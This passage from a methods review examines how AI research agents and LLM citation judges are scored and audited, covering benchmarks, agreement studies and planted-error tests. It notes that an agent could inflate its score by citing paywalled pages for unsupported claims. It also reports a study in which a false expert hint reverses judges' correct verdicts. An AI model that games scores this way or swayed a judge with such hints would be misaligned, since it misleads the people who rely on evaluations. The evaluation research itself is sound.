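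Across all 1,600 answers, the judge marked 3,863 groups correct, 3,374 incorrect and 448 unverifiable. A human reviewer agreed with 94.5% of a sample of these verdicts, but accepted the judge's grouping without checking it.

Let *C* be the number of correct groups in an answer, *U* the number of unverifiable groups and *M* the number of all groups. The main formulas are:

- Answer Score = 100 × min(*C*, *N*)/*N*
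- Upper Score = 100 × min(*C* + *U*, *N*)/*N*
- Answer Precision = 100 × *C*/max(*M*, 1)

The Answer Score measures how much of the request the answer verifiably fulfils. The Upper Score is what the Answer Score would be if every unverifiable group were correct. Answer Precision is the share of returned items that the judge confirmed.

The first two formulas apply only when the rubric treats *N* as a minimum, which it did for 164 of the 1,600 answers. For 1,294 answers, the rubric treated *N* as an exact number. In those cases the denominator is the larger of *N* and *M*, so extra items can lower the score. For the other 142 answers, the denominator is *M*.

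Suppose an agent returns four wardrobes when the user asked for three, and the judge finds two correct, one incorrect and one unverifiable. Answer Precision is 50 however the judge interprets the request, but the other two scores depend on that interpretation.

| How the rubric treats the number | Answer Score | Upper Score |
|---|---|---|
| At least three | 2/3, or 66.7 | 3/3, or 100 |
| Exactly three | 2/4, or 50 | 3/4, or 75 |
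| All items returned | 2/4, or 50 | 3/4, or 75 |

When the number is exact, the Answer Score equals Answer Precision unless the agent returns too few items. This helps explain why the two averages are close for most models. The top model, GPT-6.1-Sol, had an Answer Score of 68.80 and an Answer Precision of 68.34.

The judge writes a new rubric for every answer, even when 16 models answer the same question. The required number was the same in all 16 rubrics for 87 of the 100 tasks, but the number of conditions matched for only one task. Some of this variation is harmless, since one rubric may list "white with two doors" as one condition and another as two. But if a rubric leaves out a condition, the model it grades gets an easier test than the others. Liu, Li and Tan did not rescore the answers with a common rubric, so it is unclear how much this affects the ranking. *Mind2Web 2* avoids the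 problem by applying the same script to every agent.

### Three rules for an unreadable page

Suppose an answer makes ten claims with links. The judge finds that four have support and two do not, and it cannot open the pages for the other four. It could treat those four claims in three ways:

1. Count them as unsupported. The score is 4/10, or 40%.
2. Drop them from the denominator. The score is 4/6, or 67%.
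3. Report them separately. The judge confirmed 40% of the claims and could not check another 40%, so the true share lies between 40% and 80%, provided its other verdicts are right.

The first rule, which *Mind2Web 2* uses, encourages agents to cite pages that anyone can open, but it penalizes agents that cite subscription journals or shops with strict bot checks.

Dropping the claims avoids this penalty but is easy to exploit. If the agent in the example cited paywalled pages for its two unsupported claims, its score would rise from 67% to 100% without any improvement in the answer. Even without such tactics, the score is reliable only if the unread pages support their claims about as often as the readable ones do.

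Reporting the claims separately is the most informative choice, but it produces a range, and a leaderboard needs a single number. *LongSearchEval* publishes both ends of the range as an Answer Score, which gives unverifiable groups no credit, as under the first rule, and an Upper Score, which gives them full credit. *DEER* combines the first and third rules by keeping claims with unreadable sources in the denominator of its factuality measure and also reporting the share of sources the judge could open.

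It is less clear how other judges treat a page that fails to load. The FACT paper defines only two verdicts and states no rule for this case. Chen and colleagues use three labels, "supported", "contradicted" and "insufficient", but have none for a page that the judge could not read.

The choice can change which system appears better. In *LongSearchEval*, the judge could not verify 11.0% of the groups from Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, the highest share of any model, compared with 5.1% for Nemotron-3-Ultra. The table shows their scores under each treatment. The middle row is an estimate, calculated by dividing each model's Answer Precision by the share of its groups that the judge could verify.

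| Treatment of unverifiable groups | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Nemotron-3-Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| No credit (Answer Score) | 38.51 | 43.35 |
| Dropped (estimate) | about 43.5 | about 45.5 |
| Full credit (Upper Score) | 50.15 | 48.53 |

Nemotron leads Gemini by 4.84 points if unverifiable groups get no credit, but Gemini leads by 1.62 points if they all get full credit. Excluding those groups leaves Nemotron ahead by about two points.

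Full credit would add 11.64 points to Gemini's score and 5.18 to Nemotron's. If both models received the same share of this credit, that share would have to be above about 75% for Gemini to overtake Nemotron. Across all models, 53% of the groups that the judge could verify were correct. Nemotron is therefore more likely to be ahead, unless the unreadable pages were unusually good sources.

Neither ranking is certain with only 100 tasks, though. The top two models in the study were 2.92 points apart, and the 95% interval for that difference ran from −5.67 to 11.99.

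### General judges and task-specific scripts

A general judge's clearest advantage is that it needs much less labour. In *LongSearchEval*, writing the rubrics and checking all 1,600 answers cost an estimated $677 in model fees, or about 42 cents per answer. *DEER* costs $0.50 to $1 per report, including its scores for quality. By comparison, the tasks and scripts of *Mind2Web 2* took nearly eight hours of human work per task. A general judge can also score answers to questions users have just asked, for which nobody has written a script.

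These evaluations still require some human work. Liu, Li and Tan adapted the wording of their tasks and excluded those that depended on maps, logins or decisive visual evidence. In *DEER*, the claim checker works on any report, but experts wrote separate guidance for each of the 50 tasks to help a model score report quality.

General judges also check more of an answer than a task-specific script does. FACT checks every statement with a link, and *ReportBench* checks many without one, so they are better at finding an invented detail in a long report. However, FACT gives every statement-link pair the same weight, so an error in the central finding lowers the score no more than an error in a background date.

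Task-specific scripts are much better at detecting what an answer leaves out. If a user asks for five pieces of furniture and the agent describes only the wardrobe but cites every claim correctly, FACT gives the answer a citation accuracy of 100%. The number of effective citations may be low, but the agent could raise it by adding well-sourced facts the user didn't ask for, such as the history of wardrobes.

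*LongSearchEval* handles this example better because, with *N* set to 5, a single correct item earns an Answer Score of 20. But its judge can detect a missing requirement only if its own rubric contains that requirement. It also checks each group separately, so it is poorly suited to conditions on the whole list, such as the total budget, which the *Mind2Web 2* tree checks at its root.

*ReportBench* looks for omissions by comparing the works an agent cites with the bibliography of the original survey paper. OpenAI Deep Research cited about 10 works per report, while the bibliographies averaged 153 entries, so it could have found at most about 6.5% of the entries. It found 3.3%. The measure therefore depends heavily on how many works a report cites, and Li and colleagues treat it as secondary.

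For this reason, several benchmarks combine a general citation checker with criteria for each question. Chen and colleagues measure coverage with expert-written rubrics, including one set with about 26 criteria per question. In the second scoring method of *DeepResearch Bench*, a language model writes criteria for each task and compares the report with a reference report. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) makes judging more task-specific by refining the *DeepResearch Bench* prompts and adding a structured checklist to the tasks.

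## How often judges agree with human readers

Both kinds of judge depend on a language model's verdicts. The usual way to test those verdicts is to ask a person the same questions and count how often the person and the model agree. This test treats the person's answers as correct, so any mistakes in them make it less reliable.

### The study behind the 99% figure

*Mind2Web 2* drew 15 of its 130 tasks at random and took two answers to each, from different agents. These answers had been set aside while the scripts were being revised. The sample excluded answers that had failed completely, because they would have revealed little. One person judged all 30 answers. This evaluator had never worked on the judge agents but knew the tasks well from earlier work classifying agents' errors.

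The evaluator first reviewed the 15 rubrics, before seeing any answers, and accepted them all, with small suggestions about partial credit on two. The evaluator then scored every leaf of each tree 1 or 0 without seeing the judge's verdicts, for a total of 720 checks, an average of 24 per answer.

The evaluator and the judge disagreed on 35 checks. An experienced developer of the judge agents reviewed these with the evaluator, and they settled on a cause for each.

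| Cause of the disagreement | Checks |
|---|---|
| Mistake by the evaluator | 27 |
| Page text hidden in a collapsed section | 4 |
| Verifier too strict or too lenient | 3 |
| Two cited pages that contradicted each other | 1 |

The judge and the evaluator agreed on 685 of 720 checks, or 95.1%. The researchers then counted the judge as correct on the 27 checks where the evaluator had been wrong. They did the same where cited pages were contradictory, since the benchmark requires only one cited page to support a claim. That left seven errors, so the reported agreement is 713 out of 720, or 99.03%.

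### Errors that nobody looked for

Agreement rose from 95.1% to 99.03% after the researchers re-examined only 35 of the 720 checks. This procedure can raise a judge's score but not lower it. If the evaluator and the judge misread a page in the same way, they agree, and the check counts as correct.

The number of such errors depends on whether the judge and the evaluator tended to fail on the same checks. The evaluator was wrong on 27 of the 713 checks that the judge got right, or 3.8%. If it was wrong equally often where the judge was wrong, the expected number of hidden errors beyond the seven known ones is less than one. But if the same things mislead both, such as a page with two similar prices, there could be several times as many hidden errors. Re-examining a random 100 of the checks on which they agreed would have given a rough estimate.

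The review of the disagreements was not neutral either. The developer had an interest in the result, and the evaluator may have conceded some points too readily. If all 27 concessions were mistaken, the judge made 34 errors and its accuracy was 95.3%. The true accuracy is probably much closer to the reported figure, but the study does not show how close.

The 720 checks are also not independent, because they come from only 30 answers and one cause can produce several errors. A single website could account for all four errors caused by details hidden in collapsed sections. With seven errors, treating the checks as independent gives a 95% interval of about 98.0% to 99.6% for the judge's accuracy, but the real uncertainty is greater.

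Many of the checks probably did not involve a web page. In the LLaVA script, 13 of the 20 leaves do not. If that proportion held for the whole sample, about 250 of the 720 checks would have used a cited page, and seven errors would be nearly 3% of them. One script is a weak basis for this estimate, but the 99.03% figure clearly measures more than citation checking.

The figure also does not cover faults in the rubrics, such as the LLaVA script accepting repeated names, because the evaluator was told to follow the rubrics strictly.

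### Accuracy and the catch rate

Someone using a judge to find bad citations mainly wants to know its catch rate, the share of unsupported claims it rejects. *Mind2Web 2* reports only totals. It omits the number of checks that the evaluator failed and how many of the Verifier's three mistakes were too lenient, so the catch rate cannot be calculated.

Let *π* be the share of claims that are unsupported, *a* the judge's false acceptance rate and *r* its false rejection rate. Then:

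- Accuracy = 1 − *πa* − (1 − *π*)*r*
- Catch rate = 1 − *a*

When *π* is small, false acceptances barely affect the accuracy. For example, a hypothetical judge that makes seven errors in 720 checks, all false acceptances, has an accuracy of 99.03% in every row of the table below.

| Unsupported claims among the 720 (hypothetical) | Claims caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 360 | 353 | 98% |
| 72 | 65 | 90% |
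| 36 | 29 | 81% |
| 14 | 7 | 50% |

The actual judge is probably better than the lower rows suggest. The four errors from collapsed sections were false rejections, since the support was on the page but hidden from the judge, so at most three of the known errors were false acceptances. Even if the sample had only 36 unsupported claims, the judge would have caught at least 92% of them. The sample probably had more than 36, because even the best agent fully completed only 28% of these tasks.

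Hidden errors could still lower the catch rate substantially. Suppose there were 36 unsupported claims and that, besides the three known false acceptances, the evaluator and the judge had both wrongly accepted another five. Accuracy would fall by less than a percentage point, to 98.3%, but the catch rate would fall from 92% to 78%.

### An audit that shows both kinds of error

Liu and colleagues published a full breakdown for their general judge, *LongSearchEval*. For each of their 100 tasks, they randomly picked answers from two of the 16 models. A reviewer opened the cited links and labelled 946 answer groups without seeing the judge's verdicts. The researchers locked these labels before comparing them with the verdicts and did not revise any disagreements afterward.

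| Reviewer's label | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Judge: unverifiable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 475 | 22 | 1 | 498 |
| Incorrect | 21 | 373 | 5 | 399 |
| Unverifiable | 2 | 1 | 46 | 49 |

The labels matched for 894 groups, or 94.5%. If the reviewer was always right, the judge passed 5.3% of the incorrect groups and rejected 4.4% of the correct ones. These rates are similar, so the judge did not reach that level of agreement by favouring one verdict.

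The study also reports Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters' agreement exceeds what they would reach by chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With *p* as the observed agreement and *e* as the agreement expected by chance:

*κ* = (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*)

Two raters who assigned these labels at random, in the same proportions as the judge and the reviewer, would agree on about 45.7% of groups. Kappa is therefore (0.945 − 0.457)/(1 − 0.457), or 0.90.

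A second reviewer independently labelled 172 of the groups and agreed with the first on 93.0% of them (kappa 0.86). The judge and a careful reader thus seem to disagree about as often as two careful readers do. The judge agreed with the first reviewer slightly more often than the second reviewer did, but the difference means little because the 95% intervals overlap, at 92.0% to 96.7% for the judge and 87.7% to 97.7% for the second reviewer.

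At that level, the test can barely distinguish a good judge from an excellent one, because even a perfect judge would disagree with the first reviewer wherever that reviewer was wrong. In the shared sample, the first reviewer marked 57 groups incorrect. The second marked six of those correct, so at least one reviewer must have been wrong about each of the six.

Liu and colleagues calculated these intervals by resampling whole tasks, which accounts for the dependence between groups from the same task. The judge's interval is 4.8 points wide. It would have been about 2.9 points wide if all 946 groups had been independent, so the sample carries about as much information as 350 independent groups. *Mind2Web 2* took 48 checks per task, compared with about nine groups per task in this audit, so it may well lose more information to this dependence.

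The judge's errors also partly cancelled out. Its Answer Score for a single answer differed from the reviewer's by an average of 4.9 points on a scale of 0 to 100, but its average over all 200 answers was only 0.8 points higher. On 60 tasks, the judge and the reviewer each scored one of the two answers higher than the other, and they favoured the same answer on 56 of them. The audit therefore gives more reason to trust a model's average over 100 tasks than the score of any one answer.

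The audit did not check how the judge divided answers into groups. The researchers also decided details of the protocol after seeing earlier comparison results, although the reviewers did not see the verdicts on the items they labelled.

### How a judge's errors change the score

The human check of FACT was much smaller. Du and colleagues compared verdicts from its model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with human verdicts on 100 randomly chosen statement-link pairs. The model agreed with 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts (the catch rate). A much larger study in the same paper, with more than 70 annotators and 225 hours of work, tested the scoring of report quality and did not test FACT.

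They did not report how many of the 100 pairs were unsupported. If there were 25, which would fit both percentages exactly, the 92% catch rate would come from 23 claims caught and two missed, with a 95% interval of about 74% to 99%.

Even so, having both rates makes it possible to estimate how the judge distorts a system's citation accuracy. If *s* is the true share of citations that are supported, the judge will report on average

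(1 − *r*)*s* + *a*(1 − *s*) = 0.96*s* + 0.08(1 − *s*).

A system with 90% good citations would score 87.2%, and one with 40% would score 43.2%. The judge slightly underrates good systems and overrates bad ones, so a real gap of 50 points shrinks to 44. When two-thirds of a system's citations are good, the two kinds of error cancel out.

Inverting the same formula gives an estimated true citation accuracy of about 79.5% for OpenAI Deep Research, compared with the published 78.0%. This small correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on every system's reports, which a sample of 100 pairs cannot establish.

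### When the experts are wrong

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested the human readers themselves. They recruited PhD students to check deep research reports on questions from the students' own specialities. Each student had published on the subject as first author and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. The students judged about 40 claims per report.

About a quarter of the items were hidden tests whose answers the researchers already knew, and the experts knew that their full payment depended on passing such tests. The researchers made the false test items by altering real sentences from the reports, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualifier. For the true items, they chose narrow claims and confirmed that the cited source supported them.

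The experts labelled only 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). The researchers had planted errors in 120 of these claims, so rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. Given these totals, the experts accepted between 33 and 56 of the planted errors (28% to 47%). The test itself seems sound, because the experts agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers when the researchers showed them how the hidden claims were built, about a month after the labelling ended.

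The experts had to decide whether a claim was true according to the scientific literature, which is much harder than deciding whether one page supports it, so this result does not mean that people misread 39% of cited pages. Ordinary reports also contain far fewer errors than the hidden set did, so a reader who tends to accept claims would judge them more accurately.

Some difficulties apply to any long checking job. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that annotators' attention declined over long sessions, and that a second annotator from a slightly different field often deferred to the first. This deference raised their agreement without making the labels more accurate.

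The experts then reviewed the verdicts and reasoning of three increasingly strong AI fact-checkers, and could change their own labels. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. No comparison group looked at the claims again without the AI's help, so the extra time may explain part of the gain. It probably explains little of it, because in the first round no expert corrected a wrong label when the AI checker was also wrong.

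The first round also directly measures the errors that *Mind2Web 2* could not detect. The AI checker was wrong on 39 of the 143 hidden claims, and the experts, working alone, had also been wrong on 16 of those 39. With true-or-false verdicts, the checker and the experts would have agreed on those 16, so a study that re-examined only disagreements would have missed 41% of the checker's errors.

That overlap is almost exactly what chance would produce, given how often each was wrong, so the experts and the AI did not seem prone to the same mistakes. This is mildly reassuring about Mind2Web 2, where the evaluator's known error rate was about 4% instead of 39%. If errors were as independent there, few evaluator errors went unnoticed.

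The experts were usually right to change their minds. On 40 claims, the expert was wrong and the AI was right, and the expert switched to the right answer on 32. On another 23, the expert was right and the AI was wrong, and the AI's reasoning misled the expert on four. So most of the 27 concessions in the Mind2Web 2 study were probably justified, with perhaps a few exceptions.

Labels can be wrong even when the annotators had only one source to read. Huang and colleagues ran their own checker on SciFact, an older dataset with labels for whether a paper's abstract supports or refutes a claim. The checker disagreed with 29 of 188 labels, and in 12 of those cases the abstract did not justify the label. After this review, they raised the checker's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. They, too, re-examined only the disagreements, so the review could not have lowered the estimate.

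### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The three human studies did not measure the same thing, so a judge that scores 99.03% is not necessarily better than one that scores 94.5%. *Mind2Web 2* makes a similar comparison between its own result and the rates for automatic judges of simpler web tasks, which are typically below 90%.

| Study | What one verdict covers | Agreement with the human | Correction after reviewing disagreements |
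|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind2Web 2* | One yes-or-no check | 95.1% | Raised to 99.03% |
| Liu and colleagues | One item with all its conditions | 94.5% | None |
| Du and colleagues | One statement and its link | Between 92% and 96% | None reported |

The first two figures are almost the same before any correction, but even they are not directly comparable, because a verdict on a whole item combines verdicts on several conditions. If its errors were independent, a judge that assessed 99% of single conditions correctly would assess only 95% of five-condition items correctly.

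Agreement also depends on how difficult the claims are, what share of them are unsupported, and how carefully the readers worked. Determining which of two judges is better requires running both on the same claims and pages and comparing them with the same labels.

A good agreement study can show that, on a certain kind of task, a judge's verdicts match a careful reader's about as closely as another reader's would. A developer could then reasonably use the judge in place of a person for that kind of task. The study provides little evidence about errors that careful readers also miss, because measuring those requires claims whose correct verdict is known in advance.

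## Experiments with known errors

Researchers can measure how often a judge accepts bad citations by planting the errors themselves. They take a claim with a good source, change a date or swap the link, and see whether the judge still accepts it. The share of planted errors it accepts directly measures its false acceptance rate. An error that a human reader would have missed still counts as the judge's mistake, which it would not in an agreement study.

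In a small experiment in *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel of language models checked 600 claims against reference texts. Half the claims were clean, and the other half had an added statement that the reference did not contain. The panel accepted all 300 clean claims and 42 of the 300 altered ones. It was right on 93% of the claims, about as often as judges agree with human readers, but it missed 14% of the errors. An earlier version of the paper reported a false acceptance rate of zero because a simulation had filled in the correct answers instead of running the models.

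### One report with hundreds of altered claims

To build their test set, the Deep-Research Citation Benchmark (July 2026), Leung and colleagues generated overviews of 25 topics, from Amtrak to Antarctic penguins, with links to sources, and joined them into one long report. They then altered about 60% of the claims using 19 kinds of edit. Some edits changed a date or a name, some swapped cause and effect, and some replaced the link with one to a real page about something else.

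Each of the 624 claim-link pairs needed two labels, one for whether the page was relevant and one for whether it supported the claim, for a total of 1,248 labels. Six language models labeled the pairs first, and a person reviewed all the labels. The models were unanimous on 870 labels, and the person settled the other 378, of which 263 concerned relevance and 115 support. In the final labels, 79.3% of the pages were relevant but only 18.4% supported their claims.

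That second figure is oddly low. If about 40% of the pairs were unaltered, more than half of those must have failed too. The benchmark therefore contains many natural errors, made by the model that wrote the overviews. Nobody planted these errors, so their labels depend on the six models and the reviewer.

Eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then acted as judges. The paper's text gives false rejection rates for only two of them, but its other results are enough to work out the rest. Let *n* be the 624 pairs and *P* the 115 that are supported. If a judge passes *m* pairs, of which *t* are supported, then:

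- F1 = 2*t*/(*m* + *P*)
- *κ* = 2(*nt* − *Pm*)/(*m*(*n* − *P*) + *P*(*n* − *m*))

The published F1 and kappa for each judge give two equations that can be solved for *t* and *m*. The false acceptance rate is then (*m* − *t*)/(*n* − *P*), and the false rejection rate is 1 − *t*/*P*. For the two judges with published false rejection rates, the calculated rates are within half a percentage point of the published ones. The last two columns of the table show the results for factual support. Costs are relative to the cheapest judge.

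| Judge | Cost | F1, relevance | F1, support | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.649 | 2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.724 | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.710 | 5% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.671 | 14% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.708 | 11% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.670 | 2% | 45% |
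| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.726 | 2% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.750 | 3% | 32% |

Leung and colleagues conclude that cheap judges can compete with expensive ones, and the error rates support this. Opus 4.6 costs about 23 times as much as GPT-5-mini. The two reject good citations about equally often, but GPT-5-mini accepts roughly 25 of the 509 bad ones, compared with 14 for Opus. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs 14 times as much as GPT-OSS-120B and has nearly the same error rates.

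The paper also reports that the judges are statistically indistinguishable on factual support because their confidence intervals for F1 overlap. This is true only of F1. GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 70 bad citations and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted about 10, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Three of the judges are lenient and five are strict, and price doesn't determine which.

All eight models reject too many good citations. If the same error rates held for a system with 80% good citations, GPT-5.4-mini would accept 68% of its citations and GPT-OSS-120B would accept 43%. These rates may not hold, since they come from a single document with only 115 supported claims.

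The judges were even stricter on relevance, passing between 42.9% and 72.0% of the pages when 79.3% were relevant. The wording of the relevance prompt probably explains part of this, because a judge told to check whether a page provided "supporting information" could reasonably fail one that was on topic but contradicted the claim.

The ranking changed on the hard cases. GPT-5.4-mini's F1 for support rose from 0.671 to 0.780, while Opus 4.6's fell from 0.750 to 0.672. None of the six models that did the first labelling agreed with the reviewer on more than 67% of the hard support decisions. Two of those six, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4.6, were also among the eight judges, which may have helped their scores a little.

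The judges rejected between 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the kind of edit. Negations were the easiest to catch, and the hardest were edits that credited the wrong person, understated a figure or mixed true and false details. These rates probably overstate how well the judges detected the edits. More than half of the unaltered claims lacked support, so many altered claims had presumably lacked it before the edit, and a judge could reject those without noticing the change. If the judges rejected every claim that already lacked support, an overall rate of 86% would mean that they caught only about 70% of the edits that made a supported claim unsupported.

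### Small errors in court citations

A benchmark built from legal briefs avoids much of this problem, because lawyers wrote most of the original citations carefully. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) took 1,000 excerpts from briefs filed in US federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have drafted them with ChatGPT, and planted errors in half. They also added 300 statements that language models had written about what courts decided, and checked each statement against Westlaw, a subscription database. The full set, published in June 2026, has 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them faulty.

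The planted errors were of five types:

- a citation to a case that does not exist
- a case name attached to another case's reference number
- a wrong page number within the right case
- a quotation with one or two words replaced by synonyms
- a false account of what the court decided

The judges could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, and had up to 30 steps for each excerpt. The table shows the share of errors that each of three judges caught. Opus 4.8 ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the other two used a program written for the study.

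| Type of error | GPT-5 | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Name and reference do not match | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| Altered quotation | 95% | 72% | 79% |
| False account of the decision | 83% | 66% | 60% |
| Wrong page number | 53% | 4% | 19% |

A single lookup can expose either of the first two errors. To catch the others, the judge has to find and read the opinion, and it catches a smaller share of them. In the study's own program, GPT-5 spent more of its steps searching inside opinions than the other models did, which probably helped it with quotations and decisions.

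Judge models miss wrong page numbers partly because they often can't access the text with its page numbers. Many opinions show their official page numbers only in subscription databases, and about a fifth of the opinions that the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. But the models also misread pages they do have. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on legal citations that point to a particular page. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages they missed, the model wrote that the page "expressly states" the supporting text, which was not there.

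This mistake differs from the one in *JuryProbe*, where the added statements were missing from the reference but did not contradict it. A judge that looks for contradictions will pass such statements. It could also pass an invented detail about how long a wardrobe lasts if the shop's page doesn't mention it.

GPT-5 caught the most errors overall, 84%, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained one. Opus 4.8 caught 63%, and 76% of the passages it flagged contained an error. Some of the apparent false alarms were real mistakes. In material carefully chosen as "clean", the judges found more than ten slips by the lawyers themselves, such as misspelled case names, and Liu and colleagues corrected the labels.

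### When a database has no record

The legal test set included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find, mostly because they used Westlaw's own numbering. Any judge that treated a failed lookup as proof of fabrication would reject them all. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of the 132, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Opus 4.8 flagged 14.

One of them was *Walters v. Benedict College*, an unpublished 2006 order from a South Carolina federal court. GPT-5 looked up its number on CourtListener and got an error indicating that the citation did not exist. It then searched the web and found a document from another federal case that cited the order under the same number. A later search of Google Scholar returned nothing. GPT-5 still accepted the citation, on the grounds that an unpublished order might well be missing from both free databases.

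Opus 4.8 had fewer false alarms partly because it often searched for the opinion by its content without checking the reference number. This avoids rejecting real cases, but it could also miss a wrong number.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested language models on 2,526 bibliography entries, some genuine and some faulty. Allowing GPT-5.1 up to five database lookups per entry raised the share of faulty entries it caught from 84% to 97%, but also raised the share of genuine entries it rejected from 41% to 48%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of genuine entries rejected rose from 13% to 43%. Models with lookups tended to flag an entry as soon as one database had no match, although none of the databases covers everything.

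False alarms matter most when fabrications are rare. In a batch of 1,000 references with 20 fabricated ones, Sonnet with lookups would catch nearly all 20 and wrongly flag about 420 others. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if several sources lack it or a record contradicts it, and leaving the rest to a person.

### Generated errors and real ones

Planted errors are useful only if checkers treat them much as they treat the errors that language models and careless writers make. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this by running the same checkers on two sets of academic references. The generated set had 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 with planted errors in the title, authors or other details. The real set, taken from scholarly manuscripts, had 2,889 genuine references and 467 faulty ones. At least two of the researchers reviewed each reference in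 it.

| Checker | Faulty accepted, generated set | Faulty accepted, real set | Genuine rejected, generated set | Genuine rejected, real set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 22% | 0% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 25% | 94% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25% | 25% | 14% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 28% | 28% | 17% | 47% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 49% | 50% | 38% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 82% | 11% | 11% |
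| Mixtral 8x7B | 33% | 80% | 26% | 26% |
| Shi and colleagues' own system | 3% | 5% | 4% | 5% |

The clearest case is GPT-5.2, which rejected none of the 3,586 genuine references in the generated set but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the real set. Its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 55.9%. The genuine references in the generated set were official database entries with complete details, whereas those in manuscripts are often incomplete or oddly formatted. That may explain the drop, but it would not explain why Sonnet 4.5 moved in the opposite direction. In any case, a test needs realistic correct citations as much as it needs realistic errors.

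Shi and colleagues nevertheless argue that their generated errors resemble real ones. GPTZero, a commercial checker, caught 72.4% of the faulty references in both the real and the generated sets, with no significant difference between them (chi-square test, *p* = 0.994). But this result covers only one checker and one kind of error, and Llama, Mixtral, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 all missed far more real errors than generated ones.

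Some of the matches are also suspiciously close. For Gemini, Qwen, Llama and Mixtral, the share of genuine references rejected differs between the two sets by less than 0.04 percentage points. Independent samples of this size would usually differ by about one point. Another team should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it.

Other tests of reference checking have had much worse results. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 models with web search 100 references, half of them valid, and found an average accuracy of 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The best model, ERNIE, reached 56%. It caught all 50 invalid references but also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones.

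Planted errors may also be atypical in more specific ways. In the legal benchmark, every planted citation to a non-existent case used an invented series of law reports. A checker that knows the real series could reject these citations immediately, so the 100% catch rates are weak evidence that it would catch fabrications that use a real series and a plausible page. Kim and colleagues found that real fabricated references usually had several things wrong with them, while planted ones rarely had more than one. This difference would make planted errors harder to catch, because a reference with a false title, authors and venue gives a checker more chances to notice a problem.

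A language model asked to write the errors may also fail to produce real ones. For *Is this Citation on Point?*, the researchers first had a model make subtle changes to legal passages. People who reviewed the results found that the model had often changed words unrelated to the citation. In those cases the citation was still good, so a judge that correctly accepted it would have been marked wrong.

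A checker that worked well before can also fail on naturally occurring citations. Naboulsi compared an automatic lookup with blind human labels on citations that models had produced themselves, with none planted, and the two agreed on only 46% of a sample. He therefore had a judge with web search recheck the 31,980 citations that the lookup had called fabricated or unverifiable. The lookup's "real" verdicts skipped this second check because they had been reliable on earlier data, but they turned out to be unreliable on the new citations.

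The same limit applies to methods that guarantee a minimum catch rate. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes such a method for judges that score each citation instead of answering yes or no. A developer runs the judge on citations with human labels and sets the cutoff so that the judge flags at least a chosen share of the unsupported ones, say 90%. The guarantee holds for new citations only if they resemble the labelled ones.

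### A false hint to the judge

The experiments so far planted errors in the material the judge had to check. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (November 2026), Brown, Pahwa and colleagues instead planted an error in the judge's instructions. They tested whether a judge that can gather its own evidence would stick to that evidence when told that an expert had reached the opposite conclusion.

The experiment used four models as judges on five sets of tasks, mostly involving code, files and databases. One set, from AJ-Bench, contained 156 answers to open-web search tasks. On this set, the judges could search freely, not just check the cited pages. Each judge first assessed an answer three times without a hint, and the majority verdict counted. It then assessed the same answer three more times with a note contradicting that verdict. The note said that a domain expert had already reviewed the work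 and confidently determined that it met all the requirements, or that it left some unmet.

The note was true if the first verdict was wrong and false otherwise. The table shows how often each judge changed its verdict on the search tasks.

| Judge | Right without a hint | Right verdicts reversed | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 113 of 156 | 41 of 113 (36%) | 35 of 43 (81%) |
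| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 110 of 156 | 30 of 110 (27%) | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 107 of 156 | 15 of 107 (14%) | 13 of 49 (27%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 109 of 156 | 7 of 109 (6%) | 10 of 47 (21%) |

Without a hint, the four models were about equally accurate, but the two Claude models were much more easily swayed, in both directions. Across all five sets of tasks, the note reversed an average of 31% of correct verdicts. A much weaker remark, from someone who admitted to only skimming the work, still reversed 11%.

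On the search tasks, a false report of failure reversed 53% of correct passes, while a false report of success reversed 14% of correct failures. Such misleading hints would therefore cause false rejections more readily than false acceptances.

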